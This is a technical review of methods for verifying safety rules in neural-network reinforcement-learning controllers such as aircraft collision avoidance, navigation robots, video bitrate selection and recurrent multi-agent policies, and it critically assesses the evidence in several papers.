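For the first six networks, both columns fall at every step, and their correlation is 0.98. Corsi and colleagues conclude that two rules written without deep knowledge of the task are a good indicator of safety, because the best of the six did almost as well as the network that met all fifteen properties.

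Horizontal CAS includes a large set of safety-critical situations with the correct advisory for each, and Corsi and colleagues obtained the collision figures by comparing the networks' choices with those advisories. The last column therefore measures disagreement about single decisions, not collisions in real or simulated flights. If the correct advisory rarely turns the aircraft towards a close intruder, a network that breaks the rules in these situations will nearly always disagree with it. The figures in the columns would then fall together whether or not the disagreements led to collisions. Some disagreements may well be harmless, such as a weak right turn where the dataset has a strong one.

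The equal rewards are also hard to reconcile with the collision figures. If the reward penalised collisions, a network that collided in 14% of encounters should have earned less than one that collided in 0.7%. Either the reward ignored collisions, or the dataset's situations rarely came up during training, or many of the disagreements were harmless.

Two of the six networks, acas_50 and acas_40, are also too poor to be of much practical interest. Each rule forbids two of the five advisories, so an agent that picked advisories at random would break it 40% of the time, and these two networks do no better. The other four still fall in the expected order, but the table has only one network at each violation rate, so it doesn't show how much networks with the same rate differ in collisions. The uneven steps suggest that they may differ a lot. Halving the violation rate from 20% to 10% reduced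 the collision estimate by about a quarter, while halving it again reduced the estimate by four fifths.

The comparison with acas_og is weaker still, because the table gives no violation rate for it. acas_og may have done well because it also obeyed the two rules.

### Equal success, unequal compliance

Corsi and colleagues tracked the safe rate and the success rate for the TurtleBot3 and the robotic arm throughout training, over several random seeds. The success rate was the share of the last 100 episodes in which the agent reached its target. The safe rate first rose with the success rate but then became unstable, and agents with the same success rate ended up with very different safe rates. Late in training, the safe rate dropped overall. Corsi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agents learning shorter paths and taking more dangerous actions to earn more reward. The final network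 from training is therefore not necessarily the most compliant.

The autonomous boat gave similar results. Marchesini and colleagues took the most successful networks from the three best training runs of a method whose average success rate exceeded 95%. Networks from the three runs broke the rule about obstacles on the left at rates of 9.3%, 5.3% and 0%, and the rule about obstacles on the right at rates of 3.0%, 4.1% and 0%. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that success and violations "are not necessarily related".

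Both papers treat this as a reason to measure violations as well as success. But the success rate already reflects many of the failures that matter, because a boat that hits an obstacle ends its episode without reaching the target. If networks with violation rates of 0% and 9.3% succeed about equally often, most of the violations can't have caused failures in the tests. They might still cause failures in the rare situations that verification is meant to find, but success rates can't show that.

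### Training with penalties

These comparisons take agents as training happened to produce them. A stronger test changes how well agents comply and then counts their failures.

Pore and colleagues trained two versions of a simulated surgical arm to grasp fat tissue and lift it to expose a tumour. Both learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, but one also received a penalty whenever the arm left its safe workspace or touched an organ. They then checked eleven rules, each forbidding movement past one limit of the workspace. The mean violation rate was 27.02% without the penalty and 3.07% with it. Both versions performed the task about equally well, with an average visible share of the tumour's surface of 0.42 without the penalty and 0.41 with it.

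Despite the mean of 3.07%, the penalised arm had a serious weakness. It obeyed nine of the eleven rules everywhere, but it broke the rule protecting the spine's side on 24.4% of that rule's inputs, compared with 91.4% without the penalty. Pore and colleagues point out that breaking some rules does more damage than breaking others, and they suggest weighting the rules differently.

Pore and colleagues also trained three policies with penalties for only some of the rules. One of these policies broke a rule it had not been penalised for breaking on 100% of the inputs, while the policy trained without any penalties broke the same rule on 11.3%. They suggest that the policy may have compensated for the limits it had learned by crossing others, but say that this needs more investigation. If they are right, penalising violations of only some rules can make an agent break the others more often.

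This experiment shows that penalizing collisions improves compliance with the rules. It doesn't test whether better compliance reduces collisions, because the penalty acted on collisions directly and the paper compares the trained policies by their rule violations.

### Violations as a penalty

Marchesini and colleagues tested the other direction in 2023 by penalising the violations themselves. The penalty is a sampled estimate of how often the network would choose a forbidden action, and it applies whenever the simulated TurtleBot3 is in a situation that a rule covers. CROP, which grew out of this method, uses the same kind of estimate. The robot can therefore learn from a dangerous preference before acting on it, whereas an ordinary collision penalty applies only after a collision.

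Running ProVe at every step would be far too slow, but the samples are a good substitute. On ten partly trained networks, ProVe measured an average violation rate of 76.53% in about two and a half minutes. A hundred samples gave an estimate of 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds.

Marchesini and colleagues compared four training methods, running each ten times: PPO without a penalty, PPO with a penalty for each collision, PPO with the violation penalty, and Lagrangian PPO. Lagrangian PPO adjusts the weight of the collision penalty during training to keep the collision cost below a limit. They used a verifier to measure how often the trained networks broke the rules about obstacles in front, on the left and on the right. The table shows the sum of the three violation rates, in per cent.

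| Training method | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for collisions | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Limit on collisions | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Penalty for violations | 1.11 | 0.31 |

(The paper prints a total of 1.21 for the collision limit with fixed obstacles, but its three rates add up to 1.17.) The violation penalty has the lowest totals, but the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The result also depends on the rule. With moving obstacles, robots trained with the collision limit broke the rule about obstacles in front at a rate of 0.08%, against 0.22% with the violation penalty.

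The clearest evidence comes from a larger test environment that the robots hadn't seen in training. It had fixed and moving obstacles, which the robots could pass through, but doing so triggered a collision signal. Marchesini and colleagues tested the best network from each run.

| Training method | Targets reached | Collision cost | Violation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
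| Penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Limit on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| Penalty for violations | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |

Robots trained with the violation penalty had a 30% lower collision cost than those trained with the collision penalty, and they reached more targets. If the paper's ± figures for this test are standard deviations over ten runs, the gap in collision cost is almost three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Robots trained with the collision limit had about the same collision cost but reached a third as many targets.

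This supports the claim that training for compliance prevents collisions, at least in this task. It is less clear how much the hand-written rules contribute, because the method also generates a rule after each unsafe event. The close match between the last two columns is also weaker evidence than it looks. The sampled violation can be above zero only when a rule covers the robot's situation, typically close to an obstacle, so a robot that keeps its distance will score lower on both measures.

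### Practising where the agent failed

In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) change where training episodes start. Their program collects and merges boxes around unsafe events, much as CROP does. With probability ε, the next episode starts inside one of these boxes instead of at a random state. ε shrinks during training so that the agent doesn't keep revisiting its old mistakes at the expense of everything else.

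The tests of ε-retrain used two simulated running robots with a speed limit, a power grid that the agent must not overload, and a navigating robot that must avoid collisions. ε-retrain was added to PPO, to a similar algorithm called TRPO, and to the Lagrangian versions of both, with 50 runs per method and task. For the Lagrangian versions, the table gives the share of training steps in which the agent broke the limit.

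| Method | Hopper (running) | Cheetah (running) | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO | 57% | 33% | 44% | 46% |
| with ε-retrain | 4% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 51% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| with ε-retrain | 25% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

The method helped a lot with the running robots and a little with navigation, but made the power grid results worse. Marzari and colleagues assume that states near a failure are also dangerous, and they acknowledge that this doesn't hold for power grids. On the power grid tasks, they restarted the agent from the exact states instead of from boxes around them.

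These figures cover mistakes made during training. By the end, all the Lagrangian agents stayed within their limits, and on the running tasks the Lagrangian agents trained without ε-retrain earned more reward. In navigation without a Lagrangian limit, ε-retrain lowered PPO's final collision cost but left TRPO's unchanged.

Marzari and colleagues also measured the navigation agents' violation rates in three of the collected boxes. These agents control their speeds directly, so the verifier checked limits on speed instead of a ranking of actions. Violation rates were lower with ε-retrain in ten of twelve comparisons. In the third box, PPO's rate fell from 0.59% to 0.22%, while TRPO's rose from 0.8% to 1%. But the boxes came from the training of the ε-retrain agents, so the test favours those agents, which could practise there. A fairer test would use boxes from the failures of both groups.

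The studies of the boat, the surgical arm, the violation penalty and ε-retrain all share authors, and most also share authors with the 2021 paper. They use similar tasks and simulators too, so replications by other groups would strengthen the evidence more than further experiments of the same kind.

### Collisions between aircraft

The aircraft rules and properties each concern a single decision. But an encounter between aircraft involves a long series of decisions, and each turn changes the network's next input. A closed-loop analysis accounts for this by combining the network with a model of how the aircraft move.

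Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis for the 45 prototype networks. They made the task easy for the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. A collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Instead of following every possible encounter forwards, Bak and Tran work backwards from the collisions:

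1. Divide all the collision states into small cells, by position, heading, speed and last advisory.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from those states until none are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range.

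If the search reaches back to a point outside the system's range, it has found an encounter that begins there and ends in a collision. To keep the number of checks finite, Bak and Tran round the positions, headings and speeds before giving them to the networks. They then replay each collision without rounding.

With about 1.27 million cells, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks also lead to collisions. In one case, the aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft can't get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

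They are more worried by a case in which the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then advises a turn that takes the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the advice.

In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The switch happens as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and the input for its angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

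They proved the system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision when using the original networks.

Such collisions are rare. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters, drawn uniformly from the system's operating range. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision. When they started with vertical separation and were losing it, about one in 21 million did. The analysis shows that the networks can cause collisions even under ideal conditions, but it doesn't compare compliant networks with less compliant ones.

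### How acceptable decisions add up to a collision

Most of these networks provably advise a turn when a nearby intruder approaches head-on, but such a rule can't prevent collisions by itself. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other from 60,000 feet apart, each at 1,000 feet per second, and the rule requires a turn advisory whenever an intruder is ahead. One aircraft's network repeatedly advises strong left, strong right, strong right and strong left, for one second each. The aircraft's heading swings 3 degrees to the left, back to the centre, 3 degrees to the right and back again. The aircraft never gets more than about 52 feet from its original line, and it hits the intruder after 30 seconds even though every decision obeyed the rule.

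An agent can also make a mistake before any rule applies. For example, the robot could turn towards an obstacle 8 centimetres away and then be too close to escape.

Single-decision checks can rule out collisions if their designers derive them from a model of the encounter. Genin, Papusha and colleagues did this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* for a simplified game in which two aircraft approach each other at constant horizontal speed and can only accelerate up or down. One aircraft, the intruder, tries to hit the other, which the network controls. In some states, the controlled aircraft can still escape at the next step whatever it does now. In others, called critical, only certain accelerations keep an escape open. If the network chooses one of these accelerations in every critical state, an aircraft that starts with an escape always keeps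 one and never collides.

Genin and colleagues divided the game into 23.2 million cells, of which 185,000 were critical. Their small trained network passed the check in only 21,400 critical cells (about 12%), and more than 90% of the other critical cells contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters reached a critical cell, so ordinary tests would seldom have exposed the problem. The checks limit an acceleration, but the same reasoning works for a network that ranks actions, where the rule would forbid every action that leaves no escape in a critical cell.

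### Choosing among trained agents

These stronger guarantees depend on a model of how everything moves. Bak and Tran assume an intruder that never turns, and Genin and colleagues assume limits on its acceleration. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such model of the people and furniture around it. Checking a rule that forbids turning towards a nearby wall requires only the network and a set of sensor readings, once somebody has measured how close is too close. This is the main argument for one-step rules, despite their limits.

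In his thesis, Corsi proposes using verification to select among agents after training, and compares it to a driving licence. For this purpose, a violation rate only has to rank the candidates correctly, not predict how often each will crash. The candidates should already be good at the task, because an agent can also comply by doing nothing.

The existing results are encouraging. In the Horizontal CAS table and the 2023 TurtleBot3 test, a lower violation measure always went with a lower collision figure. The boat experiment shows that equally successful agents can differ enough for the choice between them to matter. However, the violation measure in the TurtleBot3 test came from the test environment itself, and a designer has to choose an agent before knowing how it will behave there.

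To test this directly, researchers could train many agents, discard the unsuccessful ones, and compare those with the lowest violation rates to a random sample of the rest. They would count collisions in environments that none of the agents had seen. Distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 episodes per agent at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which is feasible in a simulator.

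A closed-loop check of the six Horizontal CAS networks could replace the estimated collisions with modelled ones. Bak and Tran report that an earlier closed-loop analysis of Horizontal CAS took 227 hours of processor time with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Their own method checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute on a 128-processor server.

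## Can a rule cover more than one decision?

Pensieve is a network that chooses the quality of streamed video. Every few seconds it picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, using inputs such as recent throughput (download speed) and the amount of video in the buffer. One sensible rule is that Pensieve should not pick a lower bitrate if throughput rises and nothing else changes. A preference, a command or a prohibition can't express this rule because it compares choices at two inputs. If Pensieve picks the fifth-lowest bitrate at the lower throughput, the four below it are wrong at the higher throughput, but if it picks the second-lowest, only the lowest is wrong. The designer therefore can't specify in advance which bitrates to prefer at the higher throughput.

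*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that local robustness checks avoid this difficulty by using the network's own choice at the centre of the region as the reference. A rule about all inputs has no such reference point, so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs. Requirements that relate several runs of the same network are called hyperproperties.

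### Monotonicity and robustness

Zangooei and colleagues study two families of such rules. Number the actions from lowest to highest, and let $\pi(x)$ be the number of the action chosen at input $x$. The throughput rule is a monotonicity rule:

$$\pi(x) - \pi(x+s) < d \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and every permitted change } s.$$

Here $s$ raises the throughput inputs by up to 0.01 and leaves the other inputs unchanged, and $d$ is the smallest drop that counts as a violation. In a robustness rule, $s$ can change every input by up to 0.01 in either direction, and the rule limits how far the action may change either way.

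A robustness rule needs some tolerance. If it required the same action for any two inputs within 0.01 of each other, the network would have to choose one action everywhere in a box, because any two inputs in the box can be joined by a path of steps no longer than 0.01. Boetius and Leue discuss two ways to avoid this. One is to limit changes in the scores instead of changes in the action. The other is to add an extra output with which the network can mark inputs where its choice isn't robust.

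A monotonicity rule doesn't need a tolerance, since a network can raise the bitrate as throughput rises and never lower it. A tolerance also weakens the rule over larger rises in throughput. If the rule allows the bitrate to drop by up to two levels when throughput rises by 0.01, a rise of 0.02 could lower the bitrate by four levels without breaking the rule.

A definition of monotonicity in one variable has to hold the other variables fixed. Boetius and Leue's printed definition omits this condition and compares any two inputs where the chosen variable is at least as large in the second as in the first. Two inputs with the same value for that variable would then need the same output even if their other values differed, so the network would have to ignore every other variable.

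### Two copies and a list of forbidden pairs

Self-composition is a standard way to check a rule about two runs, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies it to neural networks. The verifier duplicates the network and treats the two copies as one larger network. diffRL, a program by Zangooei and colleagues, does this with $x$ as the input to the first copy and $x+s$ as the input to the second.

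The choice of action is still a problem. Verifiers deal easily with "output 5 is the highest", but not with "whichever output is the highest". diffRL therefore lists every pair of winning actions that would break the rule and writes one query per pair. For the pair $(i, j)$, the query asks for an $x$ and an $s$ such that

$$f_i(x) \ge f_t(x) \ \text{ for all } t \ne i \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_j(x+s) \ge f_t(x+s) \ \text{ for all } t \ne j.$$

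With six bitrates, that is a list of ten inequalities.

Suppose the bitrate may change by at most two levels. The forbidden drops are from level 4 to level 1, from 5 to 1 or 2, and from 6 to 1, 2 or 3, which makes six pairs. A robustness rule also forbids the six corresponding rises, for a total of 12 ordered pairs. In general, $n$ actions and a smallest forbidden change of $d$ give $(n-d)(n-d+1)/2$ pairs in each direction. (Zangooei and colleagues write that only changes of *more* than $d$ levels are violations and set $d$ to 3 for Pensieve, but the six pairs they list include drops of exactly three.)

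Unless actions tie, the rule holds exactly when none of the queries has a solution. If two linked inputs break the rule, their winning actions form one of the forbidden pairs, so the query for that pair has a solution. Conversely, any solution gives two inputs at which a forbidden pair wins. When actions tie, a query can have a solution even though the rule holds, because the queries count every tied action as a winner.

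To prove the rule, the verifier has to show that none of the queries has a solution, and a solution to any one of them refutes it. If the verifier proves five of six queries and times out on the sixth, the rule is unresolved. The share of queries proved also doesn't measure how much of the input set complies, since one forbidden pair could occur at a single point or across half the box.

The method can handle actions that aren't numbers, since a designer could list the forbidden combinations by hand. For a robot, the list might include turning left at one input and right at a nearly identical one. Zangooei and colleagues leave unordered actions to future work because a "change of two levels" has no meaning for such actions.

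### Results on three control systems

Zangooei and colleagues limited each query to ten minutes. For Pensieve, they compared networks with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters at several points in training. They also varied how much of each input's range the rules covered. Most queries produced a verdict when the rules covered the middle 60% or 80% of each range. When the rules covered the full range, many more timed out, especially for the robustness rule.

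These percentages apply to each input separately, so they overstate how much of the input space the rules cover. Pensieve has 25 inputs, six of which describe the available bitrates and don't need to vary. With the other 19 limited to the middle 80% of their ranges, the rules cover about 1.4% of the volume. With the middle 60%, they cover about 0.006%.

The two networks earned nearly the same reward, but the verifier left about 45% fewer queries unresolved for the smaller one. The larger network broke the throughput rule less often later in training, but some violations remained at the end. Some queries proved at one point in training also failed at a later one. This can happen because a proof applies only to the exact weights the verifier checked.

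CMARS, the second system, divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. Two of its rules are that it should not give a group more capacity because demand from other groups rises, and that it should not give a group less because that group's signal gets worse. Each of these rules needs 28 queries when there are 15 possible allocations and the smallest forbidden change is 8, and 105 queries when there are 30 allocations and the smallest forbidden change is 16. The robustness rule needs twice as many in each case.

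The two networks with 30 allocations complied best. But in one of them, changing each input by at most 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29 in a situation with little traffic and few active devices. Of the two networks with 15 allocations, the one with three hidden layers had more violations and more unresolved queries than the one with two.

No solver was best in every case. Gurobi settled every query on the two-layer CMARS networks, but on the three-layer network with 15 allocations, Marabou found up to 30% more violations. Only two solvers could read the larger Pensieve network, and in about 60% of the resolved queries, one settled the query while the other timed out. On the smaller network, this happened in 35% of the resolved queries.

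In the CMARS results, Zangooei and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN finished all the queries on the three-layer network with 30 allocations, but they also seem to say that it found fewer violations there than Marabou. This is puzzling because two sound solvers can't give opposite verdicts on the same query. Either some of the finished runs ended without a verdict, or rounding led the programs to different answers near a tie.

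The rules for Aurora, the third system, forbid reversals of its mean action, so they need no list of pairs.

| Part of each input's range | Gurobi | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 70% | All three rules proved | All three proved | All three proved |
| 100% | All three refuted | Unresolved | Unresolved |

With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each range makes up only 4% of the volume. All three rules failed somewhere in the rest.

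### Unrolling a sequence

The two copies in diffRL receive two versions of the same moment. In unrolling, the copies represent successive moments, and constraints describe how one input leads to the next. With $k$ copies, a verifier can check whether an agent can make the same mistake $k$ times in a row.

In their 2021 paper, Amir and colleagues used this to check an Aurora network whose input is a window of the ten most recent measurements of network conditions. At each step the oldest measurement drops out and a new one enters, so consecutive inputs share nine measurements. The rule is that Aurora must eventually raise its sending rate if conditions stay excellent. Aurora would break this rule only by running forever in excellent conditions without raising the rate. The verifier therefore searches for $k$ consecutive windows, all showing excellent conditions, for which Aurora never raises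 the rate.

For $k = 2$, the verifier proved within a few seconds that no such windows exist. At least one of any two consecutive decisions under excellent conditions therefore raises the rate. This proves the rule for runs of any length, because an endless run without an increase would contain two consecutive decisions that don't raise the rate. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers the rate under excellent conditions. The network would fail a rule about single decisions for this reason, but the proof shows that its next decision raises the rate if conditions stay excellent.

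The opposite rule, that Aurora must eventually slow down when it sends data at least twice as fast as the data arrives, took longer to prove. The proof needed $k = 5$ and about four and a half hours. The network has only 48 ReLUs, but the proof uses five copies of it, with 240 ReLUs in total. Shared measurements help, because the five overlapping input windows contain 42 separate numbers instead of 150.

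Almost no model of the environment is needed here, because each new measurement can take any value that fits the stated conditions, including values that a real network might never produce after the previous ones. These extra sequences don't invalidate a proof, but a counterexample may be a sequence that can't happen.

### Induction and invariants

Some rules require that a bad state never occur. Unrolling from the starting states can find a violation within $k$ steps but can't exclude one at step $k+1$. For such rules, Amir and colleagues use $k$-induction, which works backwards from the bad states.

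Suppose a system starts in state A, which leads only back to A. State C leads to the bad state B, and nothing leads to C. If the verifier searches one step back from B, it finds C, which leaves open whether the system can reach C. If it searches two steps back, it finds nothing, so the system can reach B only by starting in B or C. A separate check of the first steps rules that out, and together the two checks cover runs of unlimited length. If the search finds a sequence that leads to the bad state but doesn't begin in a starting state, the result is inconclusive, and the verifier tries a larger $k$, the number of steps it searches back.

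Amir and colleagues used $k = 1$ to prove that an earlier version of Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution when downloads are slow, the buffer is nearly empty, and the last eight downloads all took the same time. This is weaker than proving that Pensieve reduces the resolution, because the formula allows the second highest.

Another way to cover runs of unlimited length is to find an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no bad ones, and that no single step can leave. No run can then reach a bad state, however long it is. In the aircraft game that Genin and colleagues analysed, the states from which an escape is still possible form such a set, which is why their checks of single decisions could rule out collisions. Finding a useful invariant is the difficult part, and no algorithm can do it for every system.

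Amir and colleagues search for invariants semi-automatically. The user chooses which inputs or outputs to limit, and the program uses binary search to find the tightest limit it can prove. For Aurora, it found the largest possible cut in the sending rate under excellent conditions, and ranges of past sending ratios in which Aurora always slows down. These guarantees cover any single decision whose inputs are in range, but they don't show that the system stays in range. The results also showed differences between networks that had reached similar rewards in training. Some Aurora networks failed to slow down only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest, while in others the failures depended on the ratios' actual values.

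A broad rule about one decision sometimes covers a whole run without further proof. Amir and colleagues proved that DeepRM, a network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster, scores "schedule job 2" above "wait" whenever its queue holds five identical jobs, however busy the cluster is. As long as the queue stays like that, "wait" cannot be the top action at any step, even when the cluster has no free capacity and waiting is the only sensible choice.

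### Robots that turn forever

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied rules covering one decision and rules covering several to the TurtleBot3 robot. They checked 780 agents, 260 from each of three training algorithms. As in Corsi's thesis, all the agents had succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs. Each network takes seven distance readings and the target's angle and distance as input, has two hidden layers of 16 units, and selects one of three actions.

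A robot that turns on the spot can get stuck by turning left, then right, then left again. Each turn is harmless, and no rule about a single decision would forbid it. A verifier can search for this loop using two copies of the network, one for each decision. Suppose each turn is exactly 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring laser beams. After a left turn, six of the seven readings move one place along, one new reading appears, and the target's angle changes by 30 degrees. The verifier looks for two inputs linked in this way such that the robot turns left at the first and right at the second. If nothing around the robot moves, the right turn restores the first input, so a robot with no randomness and no memory will repeat the cycle forever. In an example from the paper, adding one obstacle to the robot's left changes its input enough to break the loop, and the robot reaches its target.

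The same verification checked for avoidable collisions and for overly cautious agents that take unnecessarily long paths. Amir, Corsi and colleagues report that agents their method rejected also misbehaved on a physical robot. They also report that verification worked better than gradient attacks, which search for bad inputs by following the slope of the network's outputs. An agent with a high success rate in training can therefore still get stuck forever.

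### Policies with memory

The networks discussed so far respond only to their current input, which may include a short history. A recurrent network also keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. The same observation can lead to different actions depending on the hidden state, so a rule such as "don't drive forward with an obstacle ahead" has to hold for every hidden state the agent could have when it sees the obstacle.

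Describing those hidden states is the main obstacle. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers between 0 and 1 that always add up to 1. The smallest box around the reachable states is the whole square, but the agent only visits the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the agent would misbehave at (1, 1), a verifier that checks the box reports a violation that can never happen. In real networks, the reachable set has many more dimensions and no known formula. Unrolling the network from its first step avoids the need for a box, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

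*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates what fraction of reachable hidden states lead the agent to break a rule, instead of proving that the rule always holds. Its method, RNN-ProVe, records which hidden states occur in which situations during training, then trains a classifier to predict whether a hidden state could occur in a given situation. To check a rule, it draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier labels as possible, and counts how many lead to a forbidden action.

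The guarantee's margin of error is the sum of the classifier's measured error and two sampling errors, each bounded by Hoeffding's inequality. If the measured error is 1% and each sampling error is at most 2 percentage points, the margin is 5 points. Reaching this margin with 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 examples to test the classifier and another 10,400 accepted hidden states.

The table shows average violation rates for agents that must avoid obstacles on a grid and for pairs of agents that must push a box together.

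| Task | All sampled hidden states | Exact count | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 21.2% | 13.0% | 13.4% | 1.1 points |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 4.9% | Timed out | 0.8% | 2.6 points |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | – | – | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | – | – | 1.7% | 2.1 points |

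The first column shows the effect of including unreachable states, which raises the apparent violation rate on the smallest grid from 1.4% to 23.9%. The exact count also depends on which states the classifier labels reachable. Marzari and Marchesini could determine reachability exactly on the smallest grid, and the result hardly changed. That supports the classifier, but only for a network with four hidden units.

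The guarantees are weaker than they appear from the estimates. In three of the five tasks, the margin is larger than the estimated rate, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate. The margin is also probably too small, because it is calculated using the classifier's error as a share of all hidden states, while the reported rate is a share of the accepted ones. On the largest grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of the samples and had an error of 1.6%. If that error applied to the random samples, wrongly accepted states could make up an eighth of the accepted ones and shift the rate by up to 13 points.

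### Teams of agents

Marzari and Marchesini count a violation by a team if at least one agent breaks its own rule, but they report only the highest violation rate of any single agent. If two agents each have a rate of 1.7%, the chance that at least one breaks its rule can be as high as 3.4%.

Checking agents separately is enough when the team's rule is a list of individual rules, such as "each agent pushes when it stands in front of the box". It isn't enough for a rule like "two robots must not enter the same doorway at once", because either robot may enter alone. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list the question of when separate checks are enough as an open problem. For policies without memory, diffRL's approach suggests that a verifier could place the two robots' networks side by side, link their inputs through the robots' positions, and check one query for each forbidden pair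 of actions. For recurrent policies, the verifier would also need the combinations of hidden states that the two robots can have at the same time, but RNN-ProVe handles each agent's hidden states separately.
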